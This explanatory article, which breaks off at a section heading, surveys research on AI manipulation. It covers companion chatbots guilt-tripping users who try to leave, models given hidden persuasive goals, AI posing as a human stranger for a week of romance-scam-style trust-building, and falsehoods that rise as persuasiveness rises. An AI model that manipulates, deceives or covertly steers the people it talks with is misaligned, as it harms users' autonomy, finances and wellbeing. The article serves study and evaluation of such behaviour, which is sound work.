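# Psychological manipulation by AI agents: long-term planning, human-like features and the influence on minors

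## What counts as manipulation, and when is a chatbot an agent?

Psychological manipulation by AI is influence on a person's beliefs, feelings or behaviour that bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. The systems involved are mostly chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. Researchers and lawmakers have become more worried about them than about earlier software because AI systems have become better at pursuing a goal over many steps, and because their conversation is now so human-like that many users treat them as people. Much of the worry concerns minors (people under 18).

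A user of a companion app, a chatbot sold for friendship or romance, types that it is time to go, and the chatbot replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) took this line from an audit of popular companion apps and tested it on volunteers. Most people would recognise it as a guilt trip, but it is harder to say whether it is also manipulation and, if so, who or what is doing the manipulating.

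### Guilt, trickery and pressure

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, opens with a list of everyday manipulative tactics that includes guilt trips. Philosophers agree more on the list than on what the tactics have in common. Some hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. But the target of a guilt trip can still think and usually notices what is going on. Others see manipulation as trickery that leads someone to a faulty belief or to an emotion that does not suit the facts. The farewell message qualifies on this view if the guilt is misplaced, which it seems to be, since a user does an app no obvious wrong by logging off. The message also qualifies for those who describe manipulation as pressure short of force,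 because it makes leaving slightly unpleasant. Neither trickery nor pressure covers every case, since nagging involves no trick and misdirection exerts no pressure. Some philosophers therefore count either one as manipulation, and a few deny that any strict definition will fit.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give a narrower and especially influential account in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Open guilt-tripping doesn't easily fit this definition. They suspect that the guilt-tripper usually tried to conceal the tactic and failed, which would make it an unsuccessful attempt at manipulation.

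That answer seems strained for the farewell message, which appeals to guilt openly. The message's purpose is a better candidate for the hidden part. Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, and all three benefit when people stay longer, but the message mentions only the companion's need. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. But a user who knows exactly why the company wants longer sessions may still feel guilty.

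A definition of manipulation that doesn't require secrecy is easier to apply to AI systems. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats manipulation as one form of persuasion. Under its definition, a system's output is manipulative if it is likely to shape or change what people believe, prefer or do, works by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Related terms can then be defined as follows.

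| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Influence on a belief or action that the target could in principle resist | A fitness coach gets a client to exercise more, by fair means or unfair |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence | The coach explains the proven health benefits |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason | The coach shames the client about their body |
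| Deception | Manipulation that plants a false belief | Someone who wants the house clean tells their partner, falsely, that a parent is about to visit |
| Coercion | Influence that leaves the target only one acceptable option | A mugger demands a wallet at knifepoint |
| Nudging | A change in how options appear that leaves all of them open | A cafeteria puts the healthier food at eye level |

These categories can overlap. The same coach may cite good evidence and also shame the client, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. An appeal to emotion is not necessarily manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs play on fear, yet few people would call them manipulative. People can also manipulate others with true statements, as when someone recites real recent crashes to keep a friend off a plane. Philosophers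 also disagree about nudges. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in a nutrition label, which helps people reflect, but they think the eye-level trick plausibly is manipulative, since it works best on people who do not notice it. They add that it may still be justified. Coercion differs from manipulation because it leaves the victim's reasoning intact. A person at knifepoint reasons correctly that handing over the wallet is the best option left.

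### Harm in the method and harm in the result

Manipulating someone can be wrong even when it fails. El-Sayed and colleagues use "process harm" for the wrong in the method itself and "outcome harm" for the damage that follows when the influence succeeds. If a user laughs at "I need you" and closes the app, there is at most process harm. If the message keeps a fourteen-year-old awake until two in the morning on a school night, there is also outcome harm. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm too, for example when someone gives excellent reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

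Not everyone accepts that manipulation is always wrong. The usual argument against it is that it undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life. The philosopher Sarah Buss replies that a manipulated person still makes a choice, and that courtship would be hard to imagine without some manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology erodes autonomy has to show it by testing. A common middle position is that manipulation is presumptively wrong but other considerations can outweigh the wrong, as when a friend guilt-trips someone out of returning to an abusive partner.

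The choice between the two harms affects both regulation and testing. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue that testers need the broader view, because before a release they can observe what a model does far more reliably than they can predict its effects on users.

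Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turn the distinction into two measurements. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, measured as the share of its responses that contain at least one of eight cues, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour afterwards, compared with people who read the material on static cards. A companion chatbot that tries to make users feel guilty whenever they say goodbye, but never gets them to stay, has high propensity and no efficacy. The two should be kept separate because the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success in the experiments. A conversation can also contain both a guilt appeal and a good argument, and researchers can't tell from a change of mind which of them caused it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call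 their measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

### Can a system manipulate without meaning to?

Susser and colleagues build intention into their definition. Whether a chatbot can satisfy it depends on where its sentences come from.

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. Engineers make one by adjusting a vast number of numerical settings until its predictions fit an enormous collection of human writing. That collection includes novels and internet arguments, which contain a good deal of manipulation that the model can reproduce. In a further stage, people rate sample answers, a scoring program learns to predict their ratings, and training shifts the model toward answers that score well. This is a form of reinforcement learning, training that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour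 that earned a high score. The score measures approval, and raters can approve of an answer because it is right or because it sounds authoritative.

A guilt-laden farewell could therefore have several origins. A designer may have instructed the chatbot to play a clingy character, the model may be imitating needy lovers from fiction, or training may have rewarded whatever kept people talking. The words are the same in each case, but only the first clearly involves an intention.

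Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, even in humans. Marcia Baron thinks people can manipulate without being aware of it if they aim to get their way and are reckless about how. Kate Manne describes a woman whose extravagant gifts to neglectful relatives make them feel guilty. The gifts are arguably a manipulative attempt to cause that guilt, though she does not consciously plan it. For software, *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists several options. One can drop the intent requirement, keep it and deny that machines manipulate, use "manipulation" in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care.

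*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes the first approach. It judges whether the human's response benefited the system by the system's objective function, the quantity that training increases, rather than by the system's intent. Michael Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) offers a different replacement, defining manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but whose method is not explained by an aim of revealing reasons to the other person. This definition can be applied to a mechanism's function without assuming that the mechanism has a mind. "I need you" gives the user no reason to think that another half hour with the chatbot would be good for them, so if the chatbot uses the line because it works, the line counts as manipulation under Klenk's definition.

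*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates ideas that the word "intent" tends to combine. It describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a causal diagram, with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect and on to the reward. For a hypothetical companion chatbot whose training rewards long sessions, the arrows would run from a guilt-inducing message to the user's feelings, then to the length of the session, and then to the reward. Because this path passes through the user's feelings, the system has an incentive to influence them.

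An incentive to manipulate does not guarantee manipulation, because training may have been too short or the model too weak for the system to find the tactic. A system could also manipulate by chance, without an incentive. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a minimal definition of intent. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The researchers make no claim about consciousness or moral status, and they insist that designers remain responsible.

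One possible test is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose that making users feel guilty began to drive them away. If a companion chatbot then switched to flattery or cliffhangers, and this kept them using it, it would seem to be planning, whereas if it went on pleading, it would seem more like a mimic of its training text.

Carroll and colleagues see drawbacks both to including intent in the definition of manipulation and to leaving it out. Leaving it out means counting accidents, such as a system that tries a harmful tactic once while exploring at random. Including it means measuring intent, and nobody yet agrees on how to do that, because a language model's picture of the world, if it has one, can't be readily inspected. Financial regulators also disagree, since market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the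 United Kingdom. For judging what a chatbot does to its users, the case for leaving intent out seems stronger, because a user feels the same guilt whether or not anything planned it. Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame, and the obvious people to consider are those who built and sold the product.

### What turns a chatbot into an agent

A language model on its own produces text in response to text. An AI agent also pursues a goal over several steps, and it may keep a memory, use tools or start contact without waiting for a new request each time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a cycle in which the system takes in its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the result, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. *The Shadow Self* (2026) outlines the usual design, in which a language model does the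 reasoning while added components store information and connect the model to search engines, databases and other software.

Some definitions of an agent are stricter than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires only that a system can act in the world with limited human oversight. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires that a system keep information between interactions, make plans with several steps, use outside tools, and be free to act without a person approving each step.

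The companion in the farewell example may only have produced one sentence in response to another, which does not require an agent. It would be closer to an agent if it remembered which pleas had made this user stay, had a standing goal of bringing the user back every day, and could send the first message, such as a note at breakfast about how lonely the night was. With access to the user's calendar, it could time such messages for empty evenings. Each message might be no more manipulative than the original, but the system could try something, register the result and try again, over a period in which the user may never see the attempts as connected.

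*ASTELD* distinguishes agents from chatbots partly on the grounds that chatbots lack memory and tools. Consumer products have made that distinction less clear. When De Freitas and colleagues audited companion apps, they opened new accounts or fresh conversations each time in case an app remembered the user. It makes more sense to treat agency as a matter of degree, and *ASTELD* also reports a five-level scale, from systems that need an instruction for every action to those that operate with no human oversight.

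Calling something an agent does not settle the dispute about intent. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence, to avoid assuming that it has human-like motives or moral responsibility.

### Companions, assistants and the ELIZA effect

Companion chatbots such as Replika, Character.ai and Chai offer an ongoing friendship, romance or source of emotional support, while general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT offer help with whatever the user brings. They differ more in marketing and use than in technology. The same kind of language model can power both, and someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot every night is using it much as others use a companion. But a company that sells the relationship itself has an unusually direct commercial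 interest in whether a user who says goodbye actually leaves.

A chatbot's "I need you" relies on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities such as feelings and intentions to things that are not human. The phrase could hardly work on a person who saw the chatbot only as a text predictor. Freire and colleagues distinguish this habit in users from anthropomorphic design, in which makers deliberately add human-like cues such as a name, a voice, emotional language or the word "I". El-Sayed and colleagues count such cues among the mechanisms of persuasion. They see process harm in the cues to the extent that they create a false impression of humanity, but allow that a chatbot with a human-like avatar can still argue from facts.

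Even a simple program can trigger this habit. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. People nonetheless credited it with understanding. The ELIZA effect, named after the program, is the tendency to read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its workings justify.

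Language models produce far more of the fluent, fitting speech that triggers the effect. Until recently, such speech came only from people, and listeners took it as a sign of a mind. Freire and colleagues compare the result to seeing faces in clouds, and they warn that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to stop it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that the impression of talking to someone faded quickly with ELIZA but persists with language models, and they take this to set the newer systems apart. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. A user can hesitate to log off without having decided whether the impression is an illusion.

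## How far can one conversation with an AI change beliefs and choices?

To measure manipulation directly, researchers have to let a model try it on real people, with stakes low enough to be ethical. Akbulut and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google DeepMind's own models, in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In every conversation, the model had a goal the participant did not know about, such as turning them against a policy or toward the riskier of two investments.

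### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Participants first marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of information cards, and the rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments compare a biased chatbot with biased reading material, not neutral information. In half of the chats, Gemini had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the other half, its instructions stated the goal but no tactics, and prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation.

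The experiments covered policy, finance and health. In the policy version, participants discussed a national issue and could then sign a petition and give part of their bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance version, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake an extra $1 of their pay on that choice. The health version offered two food supplements, typically a fast-acting one with side effects and a gentler, slower one, and participants could spend some of their bonus on a short trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictional, but participants learned this only at the end.

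Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of belief change. People who initially opposed the model's goal counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who were initially neutral or in favour counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The table gives the share of eligible participants who changed their beliefs or committed money, calculated from the study's counts.

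| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI with the goal only | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened preference | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked the extra pay | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
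| Health: strengthened preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where it changed both beliefs and what people did with their money. Some of this may be ordinary learning, since, unlike a card, a chatbot can answer questions about an unfamiliar investment. On policy, the chatbot changed opinions and raised petition signing from 34% to about 40%, but the small difference in donations could be due to chance.

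In health, the model that had only the goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. The health cards may have been unusually good because they were written as reviews from other users, and they changed more minds than the cards in finance or policy. The model was also unusually bad in health, where participants rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, against 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on medical topics made the model stick rigidly to the information in its instructions. If so, the result is weak evidence that people are harder to manipulate about their health.

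Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons, while UK and US participants often responded similarly. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to commit money or take a step such as signing a petition, even though fewer of them had strengthened their views. These comparisons pool the conditions, so they don't show whether the chatbot had a bigger advantage over the cards in India. They suggest that a company that tests a model only on Britons and Americans can't assume the results hold elsewhere.

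### Why counting manipulative tactics is not enough

A second language model checked each reply in the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found them in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when the instructions gave only the goal and didn't ask for manipulation. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt. Both percentages are approximate, because the model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set, where people also disagreed with each other about what counted.

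One version of the chatbot gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but this made surprisingly little difference to the outcome. Across the three subjects, nine of the twelve comparisons between the two versions showed no reliable difference. The exceptions were both belief measures in health and one in finance. Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear tended to produce less change, while those in which the chatbot maligned other groups, or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, tended to produce more. These correlations do not establish that guilt backfires, because the model may have used it mostly with people who were already resisting, and the analysis did not correct for the number of correlations tested.

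A developer can use an automated judge to count manipulative cues in thousands of conversations before releasing a model, but measuring persuasion requires people. Because the count doesn't predict the effect, it can't replace much of the human testing. A developer could train a model to stop using guilt trips, which would reduce process harm but leave the model's power to change minds largely intact. Checking a model's instructions for manipulative wording would also miss some persuasive prompts, because a prompt that only stated a goal was often just as effective as one with manipulative wording.

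Replacing the people with simulated users doesn't solve the problem either. When Akbulut and colleagues had language models play the participants, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% without. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked real people for their opinion after every message and compared the results with simulations. When an ordinary language model played the listener, its opinions did not change the way people's did, and a naive persuader swayed it too easily. About half of the people hardly changed their opinion. The others shifted a lot early in the conversation and then moved partway back, a pattern that an average would hide.

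### Persuasion by volume of facts

The best evidence on how far one conversation can change beliefs comes from experiments on political opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,977 responses from UK adults who had talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the typical condition, people were 9.4 points closer to the model's side on a 100-point scale afterward than a comparison group who had no such conversation.

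Chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, which suggests that much of Gemini's advantage over the cards came from the conversational format. The researchers also assigned each model one of eight strategies at random. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values, both well-known techniques among human campaigners, were less effective, and the moral appeals did worse than the bare instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

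Fact-checking software rated 81% of these claims accurate overall, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told a model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive.

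A second group, led by Hause Lin, found much the same in elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100. The effect was stronger among opponents. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the two previous elections. The shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer people had settled opinions about it. Here too, facts worked better than emotional appeals, and chatbots that supported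 right-leaning candidates made more false claims.

David Rand, a senior author on both projects, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", so it is hard to say how much of the persuasion was manipulation. Persuading people with relevant, true facts is fair, but it is closer to manipulation to give them many claims that are all chosen to favour one side and sometimes false, especially if the claims come faster than anyone could check them.

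### AI against paid human persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a chatbot persuades people better than other people do. Some of the 1,242 participants took a quiz, while others tried to influence their answers. Each question had two options. The persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to push the quiz taker toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

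Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was pushing in 67.5% of cases, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was small for right answers (88.6% against 85.1%), which many people would have picked anyway. It was larger for wrong answers, which people chose 45.7% of the time when Claude pushed them and 35.4% when humans did. Most people still resisted the wrong answers, and Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

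Those human persuaders had no special skill. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with much more skilled persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After being coached against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

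The debating experiments suggest that the AI's advantage came from its speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters vanished. Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude won because it expressed more conviction than people did, but in the debating experiments the AI used less emphatic language than the humans. Listeners were also bad at noticing errors, and the number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied.

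The same researchers tested whether AI could persuade people to donate to charity. After a chat, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Professional fundraisers from a company that had collected for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

However, changing someone's opinion does not reliably change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with an AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. There was no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. A safety test that only measures beliefs could therefore miss the effects on behaviour, which matter most.

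### Does it help to know the target?

Many people fear that an AI will use what it knows about someone to find the argument that will persuade them. Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive this makes the AI.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) argue in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that personalizing messages makes them a good deal more persuasive. In seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, they had OpenAI's language models write messages for particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Extraverts preferred the version written for extraverts. Matching also mattered for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities made no detectable difference. *The persuasive effects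 of political microtargeting* reports that readers also rated real political advertisements on Facebook as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) gave models information about the person they were talking to, sometimes including age, gender and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They found no clear gain from interactive messages either, which conflicts with Hackenburg's result on conversation.

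The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. In the iPhone studies, people judged which of two advertisements was more effective, and one of the two was written for the opposite personality. An introvert may well prefer the quiet advertisement to the loud one without wanting the phone any more than before. In the political experiments, a tailored message had to change opinions more than a good general argument did, which is a harder test. Those experiments also tailored messages mostly to demographics and political views, while Matz and colleagues used personality and moral values.

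An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographics, and Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and said their result might be a lower limit on what AI can do. So far, the evidence suggests that knowing a few facts about a stranger adds little to a political argument. None of these experiments gave a model anything comparable to the months of confidences that a companion chatbot may have to draw on.

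### From a paid chat to ordinary life

Most of the immediate effect wears off. In the 2025 UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month, and Lin's group found that about a third did. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their debating experiments five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that the effect on donations had disappeared. The remaining 1.9 points were still measurable after a single chat of about 15 minutes, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

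A chatbot's influence also depends on whether the conversation happens at all. Participants in these studies were adults, mostly recruited online, who were paid to talk about politics or investments. In the election experiments, they knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared this kind of set-up with something closer to everyday use. One openly persuasive chat about a universal basic income moved support by the equivalent of 21 percentage points in a vote, but a chatbot that slipped in arguments only when the subject arose naturally moved it by about one point over eight weeks. Survey experiments therefore probably exaggerate how much a chatbot could change political views unnoticed. The small effect may not carry over to companion chatbots, because their users bring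 up loneliness and relationships themselves.

The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may be swayed more easily about an invented supplement than about their own medicine, but they also have less reason to feel the fear or shame that some manipulative tactics rely on. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically expose anyone to serious harm, and they list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing.

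## What does planning over many turns and days add?

Most conversations in the political and financial experiments ended within minutes. A companion chatbot or personal agent may talk with the same person every day for months, so it has time to build trust before asking for something. Whether this makes an AI more persuasive depends partly on who or what does the planning, and researchers use "planning" to mean three different things.

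An operator, meaning the company or person running the chatbot, can write the plan, such as making friends on Monday and asking for a favour on Sunday, and the model supplies the words. A model can also form a strategy during the conversation, for example by detecting that the listener worries about money and turning to the cost of the proposal. Or it can have learned a strategy in training. If asking questions early tended to earn rewards in thousands of practice conversations, the model may open with a question out of something like habit, without working out a strategy for that conversation.

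An auditor can find an operator's manipulative agenda by reading a chatbot's instructions, but won't find a strategy that the model learned in training or forms as it goes along. These two kinds of strategy are also hard to tell apart from outside, because they can produce the same transcript.

### A week of texting with two strangers

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tests a plan written by the operator. It studies romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend or court a stranger by text for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. The researchers mapped the staffing of one scam operation, found that 87% of its workers handled the early conversations, and wanted to know whether AI could do that job. Insiders said scam workers already used ChatGPT every day to translate and draft messages, but none reported an AI running the whole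 trust-building stage alone.

The experiment included the trust-building but not the fraud. Volunteers, most from around one university, agreed to text two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought the study was about how people form relationships online and did not know that one of the strangers was an AI. Both strangers kept the conversation platonic and followed the researchers' seven-day agenda. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

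Twenty-two people finished the week. They trusted the AI partner more than the human one on an overall score that combined three questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would appear less than once in a hundred such experiments if the two partners inspired equal trust). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The AI's lead on reliability was small enough that it could be chance. For the request about the app, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked.

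A language model could not have carried out this plan alone, because it replies only when a message arrives, can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and does not track the time between messages. Gressel and colleagues therefore built software around the model that gave it new instructions each morning, with the partner's life story, the agenda for the day, summaries of the earlier chats and the latest messages. The agenda gave the small talk a direction, and the summaries let the AI ask on Thursday about an exam that someone had mentioned on Monday. Remembering such details is a large part of what people value in a good listener. If the AI had never written first, the volunteer would have had to make all the effort, but a badly timed message would have seemed pushy. When a chat went quiet for a long time, another model therefore judged whether the person had signed off or might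 welcome more, and the AI sent a light check-in only in the second case.

The model did little of the planning. The researchers set the purpose of each day, and their software controlled when to start a conversation. The model turned this agenda into conversation that suited each person, and did so well enough that some glaring mistakes didn't expose it. When it forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful. A few people suspected an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the idea. One volunteer described the AI's company as "almost addictive".

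The experiment does not show how much the plan contributed, because both partners had one. To find out, researchers would need a third partner, an AI that chatted for a week with no agenda, and perhaps a fourth with an agenda but no memory. The AI may have won simply because it was more enjoyable to talk to. Volunteers sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages. The human partners were people from the university who had six hours of training and texted as part of their regular work, and they may have shown less interest in the volunteers' daily lives.

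The sample was also tiny. Of the 22 volunteers, 46% is about ten people and 18% is four. The main text gives no statistical test of that difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, but a plausible one if they were four other people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some volunteers may just have had more use for one than the other. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled also dropped out, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to a lack of time or interest. Someone who loses interest in texting strangers is presumably harder to persuade, so those who stayed may have been unusually receptive.

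The result is even harder to apply to real fraud or companion chatbots. Installing a free app is a small request, whereas victims of romance-baiting hand over their savings. Real scammers have months of practice and might have done better than the experiment's human partners. The volunteers also believed they were getting to know a person. Users of companion chatbots do not believe this, so four-week trials with openly artificial partners are a better guide to the effects on them. The experiment does show that models from early 2025, with the right software around them, could keep up a convincing friendship for a week and then get some people to comply with a request.

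### Does a longer conversation help?

Experiments like this are slow, and they require deceiving people. Many researchers therefore replace the human listener with a second language model, which lets them run hundreds of conversations and vary their length.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how to influence people who know the persuader's strategy. Suppose a shopper thinks a gadget has a 30% chance of being good and will buy it only if that chance is at least 50%. A seller who always reveals the truth makes a sale 30% of the time. But the seller could instead announce a policy of recommending every good gadget and three in seven of the bad ones. The seller would then recommend 60% of gadgets, and half of those would be good. A shopper who knows this policy would therefore buy any recommended gadget,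 so sales would double even though the shopper reasons correctly. When the two meet repeatedly, the seller can also choose when to reveal information, and sometimes does best by withholding it until the shopper is about to change course.

Cheng and You tested whether language models are more persuasive over repeated exchanges. The models argued for claims taken from real debates, while a smaller model played the listener and gave its opinion on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive of the seven models tested, moved the listener's opinion by 0.23 points with a single message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. The other six were also more persuasive over three rounds than one.

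That could be a sign of planning, but a persuader with three rounds also gets to make more arguments and respond to the listener's reactions. The benefit also depended on the listener. When Mistral-7B was the listener instead, one message from DeepSeek-R1 was worth 1.48 points and three rounds were worth 1.81, so the gain from continuing fell from about one point to a third of a point. Cheng and You noticed that the larger models' messages became less alike from round to round, and they read this as a sign that the models were adapting what they disclosed. It could equally mean that a capable model avoids repeating itself.

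Newer models show a similar pattern in longer exchanges. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had five models argue for six turns each with simulated listeners. Each listener had a hidden profile with a personality and a way of speaking, and another model rated the persuasion on a nine-point scale. The stronger models kept getting more persuasive until the last turn, while the weaker ones levelled off earlier and the smaller ones sometimes repeated earlier arguments.

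In some of the dialogues, a model changes its approach partway through. When one listener complained that protests block traffic and bother their friends, the persuader switched from abstract principles to what protests achieve in practice. This is a strategy formed during the conversation, at least in a modest sense, but a model can respond sensibly to each objection without planning ahead. Better evidence of planning would be a model giving something up in one turn to gain something several turns later. Han and colleagues also found that the tailoring of arguments to the listener stopped improving before the persuasion did, which suggests that the later turns helped mainly because a strong model still had good arguments left.

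The simulated listeners were only roughly lifelike. In one check, five people described themselves and then debated the persuader, which also debated simulated versions of them. Across these 50 conversations, the real and simulated listeners had close average scores, but their individual scores correlated only moderately (0.45 to 0.5). In another check, the simulated listener wrote the final reply in real online debates. Identifying the debates in which the real person had changed their mind from these replies gave a score of 66.9, where guessing would score 50 and a perfect result 100.

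Simulation can also make some tactics look more effective than they are. When the persuader could see a simulated listener's full profile, its persuasion scores rose by 18% on average, whereas personal details added very little in the political experiments with real people. This is probably because a simulated listener closely follows its profile, so a persuader that sees the profile can predict its responses, and no comparable profile exists for a real person.

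### Strategies learned in training

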